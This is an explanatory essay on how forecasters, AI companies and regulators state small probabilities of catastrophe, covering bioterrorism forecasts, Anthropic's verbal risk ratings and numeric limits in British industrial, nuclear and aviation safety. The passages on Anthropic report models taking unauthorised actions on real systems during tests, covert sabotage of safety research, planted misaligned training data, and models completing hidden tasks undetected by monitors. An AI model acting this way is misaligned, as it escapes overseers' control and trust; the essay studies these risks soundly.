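A randomised trial soon gave the panel some evidence on that point. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks and the materials to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, or about five people and four people if the groups were equal in size. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the worst predictions, with medians of 30% and 40%. The superforecasters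 predicted 8% and 16%.

Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That seems a reasonable response to a trial that had so few successes and used models since surpassed by newer ones. The panel had said beforehand how other results would change their estimates, and their median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, against 5% of the internet group.

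*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist, using a simple model based on past cases and expert judgement. The estimate rises from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates make pathogens as complex as influenza, and also produces significant results in a study of how an attack would work in practice. These figures are close to those of Williams and colleagues for a related risk, but this is weak confirmation because both rest partly on what experts believe.

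### A survey with a wider definition of catastrophe

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland got much larger numbers from a Delphi survey of 272 experts. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds in late 2025, read one another's reasons, and could revise their answers. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 categories of AI risk, assuming organisations and governments took no extra measures. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines a catastrophe by examples: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harm to a whole civilisation such as the collapse of democratic norms.

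These examples differ greatly in severity. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* treats 10,000 deaths as equivalent to about $120 billion in damage. At that rate, a million deaths would equal $12 trillion in damage, 120 times the financial threshold. An expert who expected an expensive cyberattack and no deaths could therefore report a high chance of catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless reported a 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that "could kill millions", without mentioning that financial damage alone would also count.

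The format could also have raised the numbers. Experts divided their belief among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea who divided it evenly would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the two highest averages, 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. This doesn't prove that the experts were guessing, but a chance of 1 in 10,000 is awkward to express in this format. The averages are also means, which a few high answers can raise. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the mean is 10%.

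The categories' probabilities also can't be combined into a total, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps to make a biological weapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 catastrophes each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but overlapping categories are not independent. The researchers did not ask for the combined chance.

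The experts also considered a world with practical, cost-effective measures against these risks. They still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five categories and at 5% or more for all 24. MIT argues that most established risk frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. MIT may be right about the frameworks, but it treats the 10% as an estimate of how often catastrophes would happen. The researchers describe their figures as summaries of expert belief. Read that way, the survey is better evidence of which risks worry experts most than of how likely each catastrophe is.

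### Why scoring cannot settle the matter

The usual way to choose between forecasters is to compare their predictions with what happened. Suppose that 100 independent questions each concern an event with a true chance of 1%. The chance that none of the events happens is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

In 37% of cases, then, a forecaster who said 0.1% every time will look better than one who correctly said 1%.

The Brier score is the square of the gap between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *f*, the average score is

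*q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)²

Only the last term depends on the forecaster. When *q* is 1%, a forecast of 1% scores 0.009900 on average and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.009981. The gap of 0.000081 is the same as the penalty for forecasting 50.9% when the true probability is 50%. An error that would change the expected harm tenfold therefore barely affects a forecaster's score. The accurate forecaster needs about 1,500 independent questions to have a 95% chance of the better score.

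The logarithmic score penalizes confident misses more severely than the Brier score does. A forecaster who assigns a probability of zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. But overestimates of rare events remain hard to detect. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes two hypothetical forecasters who know the true chance of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, then by the essay's estimate each forecaster would have to answer about a hundred million questions for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

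These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters are assumed to answer different questions, so luck in the questions hides the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of those would have a true chance below 1%, where the forecasters differ. The essay's conclusion still holds, because nobody has 1,000 independent, resolved questions about catastrophes. Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to test, because nobody would be alive to score a correct one.

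The tournament's easier questions have begun to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 of the 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. AI reached a gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that this would happen by then, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

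This is a reason to discount any low estimate of AI risk that depended on slow progress, but it does not show that the experts were right about extinction. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both had been too optimistic about green technology. The organisers also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk. In the laboratory trial, forecasters made the opposite error and expected AI to help novices more than it did. Someone can underestimate how fast models will improve on tests and still overestimate how much that improvement will help an attacker.

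### Partial remedies

Many people treat a tiny chance as zero until somebody asks about it, and then give it too much weight. Morris describes plans to ask forecasters whether a risk is more or less likely than a known one, such as a lightning strike, so that they don't have to come up with a very small number. But the public survey showed that answers can change a lot when the question includes reference events, so researchers would need to vary those events and check that the answers stay about the same. They could also test forecasters in simulated worlds where the true chance of a rare event is known.

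Another approach is to find questions that resolve early and bear on the long-term risk. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of getting such questions from experts in *Conditional Trees*, by having them draw simplified diagrams of the events that would change their estimates. The table uses invented numbers to show how one such question, whether a breakthrough happens by 2030, could help.

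| | Worried forecaster | Sceptical forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the breakthrough by 2030 | 20% | 5% |
| Risk of disaster by 2100 if it happens | 11% | 4.2% |
| Risk of disaster by 2100 if it does not | 1% | 0.2% |
| Overall risk now | 3% | 0.4% |

The overall risk is the average of the two conditional risks, weighted by the chance of each case. If the breakthrough happens, the sceptic should raise the estimate from 0.4% to 4.2%. An onlooker should also trust the worried forecaster more, because that forecaster thought the event four times as likely. A question does not help distinguish between the two sides in this way if both expect the same result and would draw the same lesson from it. Morris says many of the tournament's short-term questions had this weakness, because people who disagreed strongly about 2100 agreed about the next few years. Forecasters may also revise their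 estimates less than they said they would, as the virology test shows.

Researchers could test small probabilities directly by measuring tail calibration, which means collecting many events that forecasters had put at about 1% and counting how many happened. If only one in 500 did, readers should probably treat later 1% forecasts from the same people as about 0.2%. By the rule of three, researchers would need about 300 such events, none of which happened, to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. They could gather that many from coups, storms and industrial accidents. But there are too few resolved cases in AI to tell whether skill at judging coups carries over to AI catastrophes.

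Taking the median of the forecasts also improved accuracy on the resolved tournament questions, by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. However, the median keeps any error that most forecasters share.

### Whether to state a percentage at all

Public argument about these numbers is mostly about "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the term to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Two people who give the same figure may therefore be estimating the chances of different events. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called such percentages "absolutely unscientific", according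 to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay in Breakthrough Journal, makes the related complaint that apparently precise figures hide weak assumptions. Its two writers have spent much of their careers studying claims of environmental catastrophe and say they have no special expertise in AI. They accept that AI brings real dangers, including misuse by criminals and governments, but would rather examine the particular ways a disaster could happen instead of relying on such figures. That is sensible, although it still requires judging how likely each step is.

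*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, a well-supported theory, or a record of good judgement. AI extinction has no comparable past cases and no such theory, and scoring forecasts cannot reveal who judges tiny chances well. The essay objects to governments using these forecasts to restrict people, because a government owes those people reasons they can examine. It does not object to companies using the forecasts privately. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* accepts probabilities that people can check against outcomes, such as how often current safety techniques fail, and rejects only going from these to a single figure for extinction.

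Defenders of numerical estimates reply that decisions depend on probabilities whether or not anyone states them. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. A government that compares only expected costs and rejects the safeguard is acting as if the disaster has less than a 0.1% chance. If officials write "unlikely" instead of giving a number, they still rely on a judgement like this, but nobody can see it or challenge it.

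*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes an American military planner named Gray, who believed that his imprecise wording had contributed to a serious strategic blunder, the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Vague wording also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* suggests that forecasters will remember "fair chance" as having meant a high probability if the event happened and a low one if it did not.

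A published probability is not correct just because people have to act on some probability, though the defenders are right that declining to state one does not avoid the judgement. The tournament's organisers knew its limits. Months before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments were poorly suited to producing usable forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. A government can do very little with a bare "10%". A range with a definition, a date and reasons is more useful because it can show whether the disagreement affects the decision.

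The middle half of the panel's estimates of the chance of the outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%. If the outbreak would cause a loss of $1 trillion, the expected loss for that year is between $50 million and $10 billion. A safeguard that removed the whole risk for $20 million would be worth buying at either end of the range. If it cost $1 billion, the choice would depend on which forecasters the government believed.

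## How do AI companies put a small chance of catastrophe into words?

AI companies often describe a risk with a phrase such as "very low", where a forecaster would give a probability range and a date. Anthropic has published enough of these phrases to compare them over time. The first report in the series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run that assessed the models in use in summer 2025. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the company's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, and covered all its models, including those it ran only internally. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered one new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) again covered the company as a whole.

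| Date | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Automated research and development | Very low |
| February 2026 | Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |
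| April 2026 | Misaligned actions by Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |

Sabotage here means that a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Automated research is a worry because models could speed up science enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or to help AI systems that have dangerous goals of their own. The first weapons category concerns individuals or small groups with few resources, and the second concerns better-funded teams, perhaps with expert help, whose weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19.

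### What the ratings measure

The February summary gives no probability or range for any of its ratings. It also gives no time period for them, although sabotage today might contribute to a catastrophe many years later.

The meaning of "catastrophic" is only a little clearer. Anthropic says it uses the word in its plain meaning rather than any legal sense, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. An attack that killed 60 people would pass the threshold in California's SB 53 but probably would not count as a catastrophe in the Risk Report. A reader who knows the law could therefore think "very low" applies to a much wider set of events than Anthropic meant.

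One figure does appear. Anthropic gives priority to kinds of sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by a very large amount, such as 50% or more in proportion. That would turn a 2% chance into 3%, or a 20% chance into 30%. Suppose that sabotage on this scale has a 1% chance of happening, and that the catastrophe would otherwise have a 2% chance. Sabotage then adds

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0001

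or 1 in 10,000, to the chance of catastrophe. "Very low" could describe either the 1% or the 1 in 10,000, and Anthropic's documents support both readings. In the pilot report, the phrase describes the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. By September 2026, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the rating describes the risk of catastrophic harm itself.

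Anthropic has also changed which events it assesses. In February, its account of sabotage included innocent mistakes by models in high-stakes situations. In April, it excluded "honest mistakes" and wrote of "significantly harmful" outcomes where it had earlier written "catastrophic" ones. The first change narrows the category and the second seems to widen it. So although Anthropic rated the risk in April as higher than for previous models, readers can't tell from the ratings alone how it compares with the risk in the February table.

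For each threat, Anthropic commits to discussing both its own marginal risk and the absolute risk across the industry. But the February summary gives each threat a single "overall risk assessment", with no indication of which of the two it is. Someone deciding whether to buy from Anthropic might care most about the marginal risk, while a government would need to know the absolute risk.

Even the order of the ratings is uncertain in places. The February summary gives three threats a version of "very low" and one "low", then concludes that risks are "low" for all four, so "low" there must include "very low". In the September system card, Anthropic says that it "continues" to assess the risk from automated research as low, and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also describes that rating as staying at "low". But the February table put it at "very low". A reader of the table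 and the card could conclude that the risk had risen, or that Anthropic was using "low" in the looser sense.

### The argument behind the August rating

By August, Anthropic had a more formal method. According to a commentary by the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it defined misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. For each kind of misalignment, this is the chance that it exists, times the harm expected if it does, times the share of that harm that gets past the safeguards, and the total is the sum across all kinds. This definition is an improvement because it includes severity in the rating.

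However, Anthropic filled in the formula mostly with words. The table shows how its main claims describe three kinds of misalignment. "Pervasive" misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, while "context-dependent" misalignment appears only in conditions so narrow that testers could miss them.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance or expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
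| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Readers can't multiply "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely", so they have to trust that Anthropic combined the words sensibly. Its claim that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" shows how much room there is for judgement. Anthropic supports the claim with four separate lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and tests of the finished models each make such misalignment "unlikely", while the training process and experiments in deliberately training misaligned models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

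To see what these could add up to, suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that each line of evidence starts from an even chance. The odds are then 0.25 for each "unlikely" and about 0.54 for each "somewhat unlikely". If the four lines are independent, the combined odds are

0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 ≈ 0.018

which is a chance of about 1.8%. If all four rest on the same evidence, the chance stays at about 20%. The words "very unlikely" fit the first answer much better than the second.

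The truth is probably in between, because the lines of evidence share an assumption. The first of Anthropic's eight claims is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to act against their overseers without leaving signs. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. A model that could hide its behaviour well might have passed the tests and looked harmless in months of ordinary use. If there is a 10% chance that the first claim is false, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the total chance of catastrophe is at least 1 in 1,000, however strong the other arguments are.

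The eighth claim rates as "low" the risk from misalignment that somebody has engineered on purpose, for instance by planting bad training data. A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so, as thezvi points out, this alone prevents the overall rating from being "very low". That holds only if "low" means the same thing in both ratings. It may mean something looser in the eighth claim, and Anthropic would have had to settle this if it had used numbers.

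### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two disclosures that the higher rating followed. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A setup mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a test where the institute had intentionally given it internet access. In both cases, the testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

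Anthropic explained its reasoning most plainly in the September system card. It had raised the rating to reflect greater uncertainty after the incidents, although it believed its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation".

This can make sense if the rating is treated as a degree of belief, which should already include doubt about the argument. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if Anthropic's argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it is flawed. With a 2% chance of a flaw, the overall chance is about 1 in 3,400. If the incidents raise the chance of a flaw to 10%, it becomes about 1 in 900. The risk that a careful person should act on has then more than tripled, even though the argument still gives 1 in 10,000.

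The rating could also include a safety margin, with Anthropic still thinking the risk is very low but publishing "low". Its explanation fits either reading. If the rating does include a margin, a government official who mistook "low" for a best estimate might unknowingly add a second one.

The February rating for novel weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", avoids this confusion by stating the risk level and the confidence separately. Anthropic did something similar in August for automated research, where Axios quotes it as being "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports" because its most concrete tests had saturated. For misalignment, "very low, but with much less confidence than in February" would have been more informative than "low", if that was what Anthropic believed.

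Raising the rating was still reasonable, even though the incidents happened in unusual tests and breaking into a website is very different from sabotaging safety research. Anthropic's case relies on noticing misbehaviour before it leads to disaster, but thezvi notes that the company found its three incidents only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old tests. This late discovery is evidence against the monitoring as well as the models. thezvi also thought the reasoning was doubtful enough to justify "low" even for someone who accepted every claim.

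Anthropic also raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons by one step, from "very low but not negligible" in February to "low, but still not negligible" in the September card. The other rating rose one step in the same report because of doubt about an argument, but this one rose because Anthropic had discovered that filters meant to block help with such weapons had failed to run on some conversations for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that most press coverage led with misalignment, and describes the filter failure as the more serious matter.

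A rating can also stay the same when the evidence changes. Anthropic's tests include LinuxArena, which measures how often a model can carry out a hidden task without being caught by a second model that monitors it. Mythos Preview succeeded 15% of the time against the monitor in use at its release. Mythos 5.1 faced a stronger monitor and succeeded 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. Anthropic also had somewhat weaker evidence that Mythos 5.1 was well behaved, because staff had used it for less time than they had used Mythos 5 before the August report. It judged that neither fact raised the risk significantly, and left the rating at "low". Keeping the rating may well be right, since a rating on a coarse scale should not change with every test result. But because the range of risk that "low" covers is unknown, outsiders cannot tell how much worse the results would have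 to get before the rating changed.

### Outside reviews of the ratings

The unqualified "very low" for automated research was the most reassuring of the four February ratings. This was the rating that METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks, examined (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR unpublished material for the review. METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It identified significant problems with the rigour of the argument and with Anthropic's interpretation of a survey on the use of its model, whose results in METR's view provided "little evidence".

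The risk may still have been low, since a weak argument can have a true conclusion. People who work with a model every day may easily see that it is far from replacing researchers, even if nobody has measured the gap. But METR's review shows that readers can't judge from a rating alone how well it is supported, because "very low" could rest on years of measurements or on a few colleagues' impressions.

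People's impressions are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. When Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, the average answer was about fourfold, but Anthropic estimated that overall progress had less than doubled. The two figures measure different things, since faster coding does not help much when the slow step is waiting for an experiment. METR suspected that the staff had also overestimated their gains.

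By September there was better evidence. Anthropic had built a test called CoBench from problems its engineers had solved. The model gets a copy of the company's code, logs and internal messages from before the solution, and has to find the cause of the problem. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. According to thezvi, the August scores were 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, the stronger model that Anthropic kept for internal use. METR also tested Mythos 5.1 for ten working days before its release and concluded that it was likely unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D" for leading-edge projects lasting several weeks. METR expressed this probability in words too, but it specified a task and a length of time, so later experience could show the conclusion to be wrong.

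Other evidence is not public. Anthropic removed many of its indicators of research speed from the published August report because it considers them sensitive. Outside reviewers can make up for this only if they see more than the public does and are free to report what they find. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers the section behind the change to "low". The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Such a review can find gaps in an argument, but it cannot establish whether the monitoring worked as Anthropic described.

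### How other developers word the risk

Anthropic rates residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Other leading developers tend to describe their models' capabilities. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety framework. Google DeepMind similarly assesses whether its models have reached the "critical capability levels" defined in its framework.

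Capability statements are easier to check, because others can give the model the same test. Anthropic makes them too, often with numbers. Its threshold for automated research includes AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Experts who tried to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1 rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4 that defines every point. A 2 means the help "saves expert meaningful time", and a 4 means it offered insights that few experts could provide. The September card does not define "low" and "very low" in a comparable way.

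The danger a model poses depends heavily on factors other than its capability level, such as who can use it and how closely they are watched. A model at OpenAI's "critical" level might do little harm if only a few vetted customers use it under close watch, while a weaker one could do more if anybody can download it. OpenAI's "critical" describes what a model can do, while Anthropic's "low" describes what the company expects to happen after safeguards, so the two words could apply to equally dangerous products. The companies also categorize threats differently. Anthropic's Risk Reports do not treat cyberattacks as one of their main threats, although its system cards assess them. Ranking the companies by risk would require them to assess the same thing.

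### Words or numbers

The argument for using words is that companies can describe a risk without claiming knowledge nobody has. The forecasters' estimates of the chance of a severe outbreak differed by a factor of 200 even within the middle half of the panel, and changing a question's format shifted the public's answers by far more than that. A company that published "0.03%" would make a guess look like a measurement, and newspapers would probably repeat the figure without its caveats. People can also know that one risk is larger than another without knowing the size of either, so "higher than for previous models" may be the best-supported part of Anthropic's April rating.

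This is a good argument against a single precise figure, but a much weaker one against a range. A company that writes "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 over the next year" acknowledges more ignorance than one that writes "very low", because the range shows how wide the uncertainty is. The company could also say which end its staff think is more likely, and why.

In February, Anthropic argued that its continued work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low. Whether it passes depends on the probability of catastrophe, which Anthropic's ratings do not give. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a yearly chance of 1 in a million has an expected cost of $10 million a year, and a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 has an expected cost of $10 billion. Many people would call both chances very low, but Anthropic's benefits to society might easily exceed the first cost and fall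 short of the second.

The usual argument for numbers is that people can check them. Catastrophes are too rare to check an estimate against outcomes, but numbers still let readers check the reasoning behind it. Readers could see whether the parts added up to the total, whether "very low" meant the same chance in one report as in the next, and how much the summer's incidents had changed the estimate.

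Forecasts of precursors could be checked much sooner. The April update includes a section on observations that could change its assessment, and Anthropic could attach probabilities to them. In February, for example, it could have published the probability that one of its models would break into an outside computer system within six months. The disclosures of July 30 would have settled that question. Twenty or thirty such forecasts a year would soon show whether its own models tend to surprise the company, which is useful to know when it calls a larger risk "low".

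## What chance of disaster do laws and safety regulators accept?

Anthropic can rate a risk as "low" without saying what level of risk would make it stop. Regulators in several older industries have published such limits as numbers. AI laws mostly specify how bad an event must be to count, but not how likely it is allowed to be.

### British limits on the risk to one person

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three regions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever its benefits, apart from exceptional cases. A risk in the bottom region is "broadly acceptable", and HSE does not usually require further reductions. A risk in the middle region is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, which means making every improvement whose cost is not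 grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

| Yearly chance of death for one person | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable for workers, except in unusual groups |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable for both |

HSE justifies its lowest figure, an extra 1 in a million chance of death a year, by comparing it with the average person's chance of dying from any cause. That chance is about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so the extra risk raises it by one part in ten thousand.

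Anyone can count deaths to check whether an industry is within the limit for workers. An industry with a million workers would have 1,000 deaths a year at the limit, enough to notice without a model. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 13,000 British workers in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) died at work, compared with 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 390,000 in services.

These figures also show that the limits "rarely bite", as HSE puts it. HSE derived the limits from the activities that are hardest to control, and calls them guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks. Most of the protection comes from recognised good practice, which HSE expects whatever the risk estimate. For example, a dangerous machine needs a guard even if someone uses it for only a minute. HSE inspectors still use this approach.

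Above that minimum, the operator's duty to spend grows with the risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of chemical sites, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It mentioned a suggestion that operators close to the unacceptable region should spend up to ten times the value of a measure's benefit. On those figures, a site near the limit might have to pay about £16.5 million for a measure expected to prevent one death.

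### Counting the dead in a single accident

A limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people could die at once. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill all 5,000 people in a nearby town. Each resident's risk is also 1 in 100,000, a tenth of HSE's limit for the public. Yet many people would think the loss of a whole town worse than 5,000 deaths in separate accidents across the country.

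Regulators use the term societal risk for the relationship between how often accidents happen and how many people they kill. They plot it as an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows the yearly frequency, *F*, of accidents that kill *N* or more people. Both axes usually have logarithmic scales, so each step is a factor of ten. A plant's curve slopes downwards because accidents that kill at least 500 people cannot be more frequent than those that kill at least 50.

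HSE sets one point on this graph. For a single major industrial site, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The withdrawn guidance draws a line through that point with a slope of −1, meaning that an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer:

*F* = 0.01 / *N*

| Deaths in one accident | Highest tolerable frequency on this line |
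|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 a year |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 a year |
| 100,000 or more | 1 in 10 million a year |

The plant beside the town passes the individual limit but fails this one by a factor of five. (The last row goes far beyond anything a chemical site could do, and HSE has not endorsed it.)

The choice of slope is a value judgement. A slope of −1 allows accidents that kill between 50 and 500 people to contribute as many expected deaths as those that kill between 500 and 5,000. A steeper line would penalise the largest disasters more. American nuclear advisers proposed something like this in 1980, with a "risk aversion coefficient" of 1.2 for early deaths. If used as an exponent, this coefficient would make one accident with 1,000 deaths count as about 4,000 deaths. British researchers later questioned such weightings, and the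 withdrawn guidance favoured unweighted expected deaths.

HSE took its point on the graph from Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where analysts had estimated the risk to people living around oil and chemical installations. After improvements to the sites, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The number is therefore based on a political decision about an estimate that people could examine, down to the particular installations and the homes around them. HSE warns that the number may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam or a crowd crush.

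The limit also applies to each site separately. If a country had 1,000 independent sites, all at the limit, the chance of at least one accident with 50 or more deaths would be about 18% a year.

### The American nuclear safety goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define it. For two decades, American officials had no method for calculating a reactor's overall risk. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), they instead assumed a severe accident, estimated its worst consequences, and required several layers of protection. The 1975 reactor study provided a method, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to calls for explicit safety goals. The NRC adopted its final goals in 1986.

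The goals limit a plant's risk to a small fraction of the risks its neighbours already face. For an average person within a mile, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. What Is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* converts this limit to about 5 in 10 million a year. For people within ten miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer.

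Nobody could check the cancer goal by counting deaths. If 200 people near a plant die of cancer in a typical year, the goal allows 0.2 more, too few to distinguish from normal yearly variation. The NRC also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating this from experience alone would take 3 million reactor-years without a release, or 30,000 years for a hundred reactors.

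Engineers therefore calculate these risks from the failure rates of parts and events earlier in an accident. A 1983 trial version of the goals limited large core melts to one in 10,000 reactor-years. A hundred reactors at that limit would have a core melt about once a century, so a few decades of operation could show that an estimate was far too low. The NRC dropped the core-melt figure from its final statement, but its advisers continued to recommend it. They also wanted at most a 1 in 10 chance that a core melt would lead to a large release.

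The NRC can treat the goals as one factor in a licensing decision, but they are not regulations, and a plant that meets them must still follow the ordinary safety rules. In 1987, the advisers recommended using the goals to judge whether the rules were adequate rather than to judge individual plants. They also warned of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk", and wanted the NRC's staff to build enough margin into the rules to allow for this uncertainty.

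American law still has no single number for acceptable nuclear risk that AI regulators could adopt. In March 2026, the NRC announced Part 53, an alternative route to a licence for new reactors (NRC, 2026). Applicants using it propose their own overall risk measures and targets, according to the law firm K&L Gates in *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026). Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticises the rule for leaving "safe enough" undefined, because it mentions the 0.1% goals without making them binding.

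### One in a billion flight-hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), "catastrophic" means that two or more people would die, usually with the loss of the aircraft. "Extremely improbable" means that the agency does not expect the condition to occur in the whole working life of all aircraft of that type. The training company Sofema Aviation (2024) gives the equivalent European number as about 1 in a billion per flight-hour, or less. This number, aviation's best known, applies to each failure condition separately, so it is not the overall chance of a crash.

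That limit applies to each failure condition separately, such as the loss of all flight controls. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where it came from. Aircraft systems were causing about four accidents in every 10 million flight-hours, and regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 failure conditions that could kill people, and shared the target among them:

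(1 in 10 million) ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

So the permitted rate of crashes from system failures, for all systems together, is about 1 in 10 million flight-hours. This excludes crashes with other causes. The figure is based on a long accident record and an assumed round number of failure conditions.

Manufacturers cannot test an aircraft for a billion hours, but they can test its parts and combine the failure rates. Suppose a control system has two independent channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. Both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is a tenth of the limit. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both channels, they will fail together about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the limit. The FAA therefore does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely. It also treats several failures as one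 unless the manufacturer can show they are independent.

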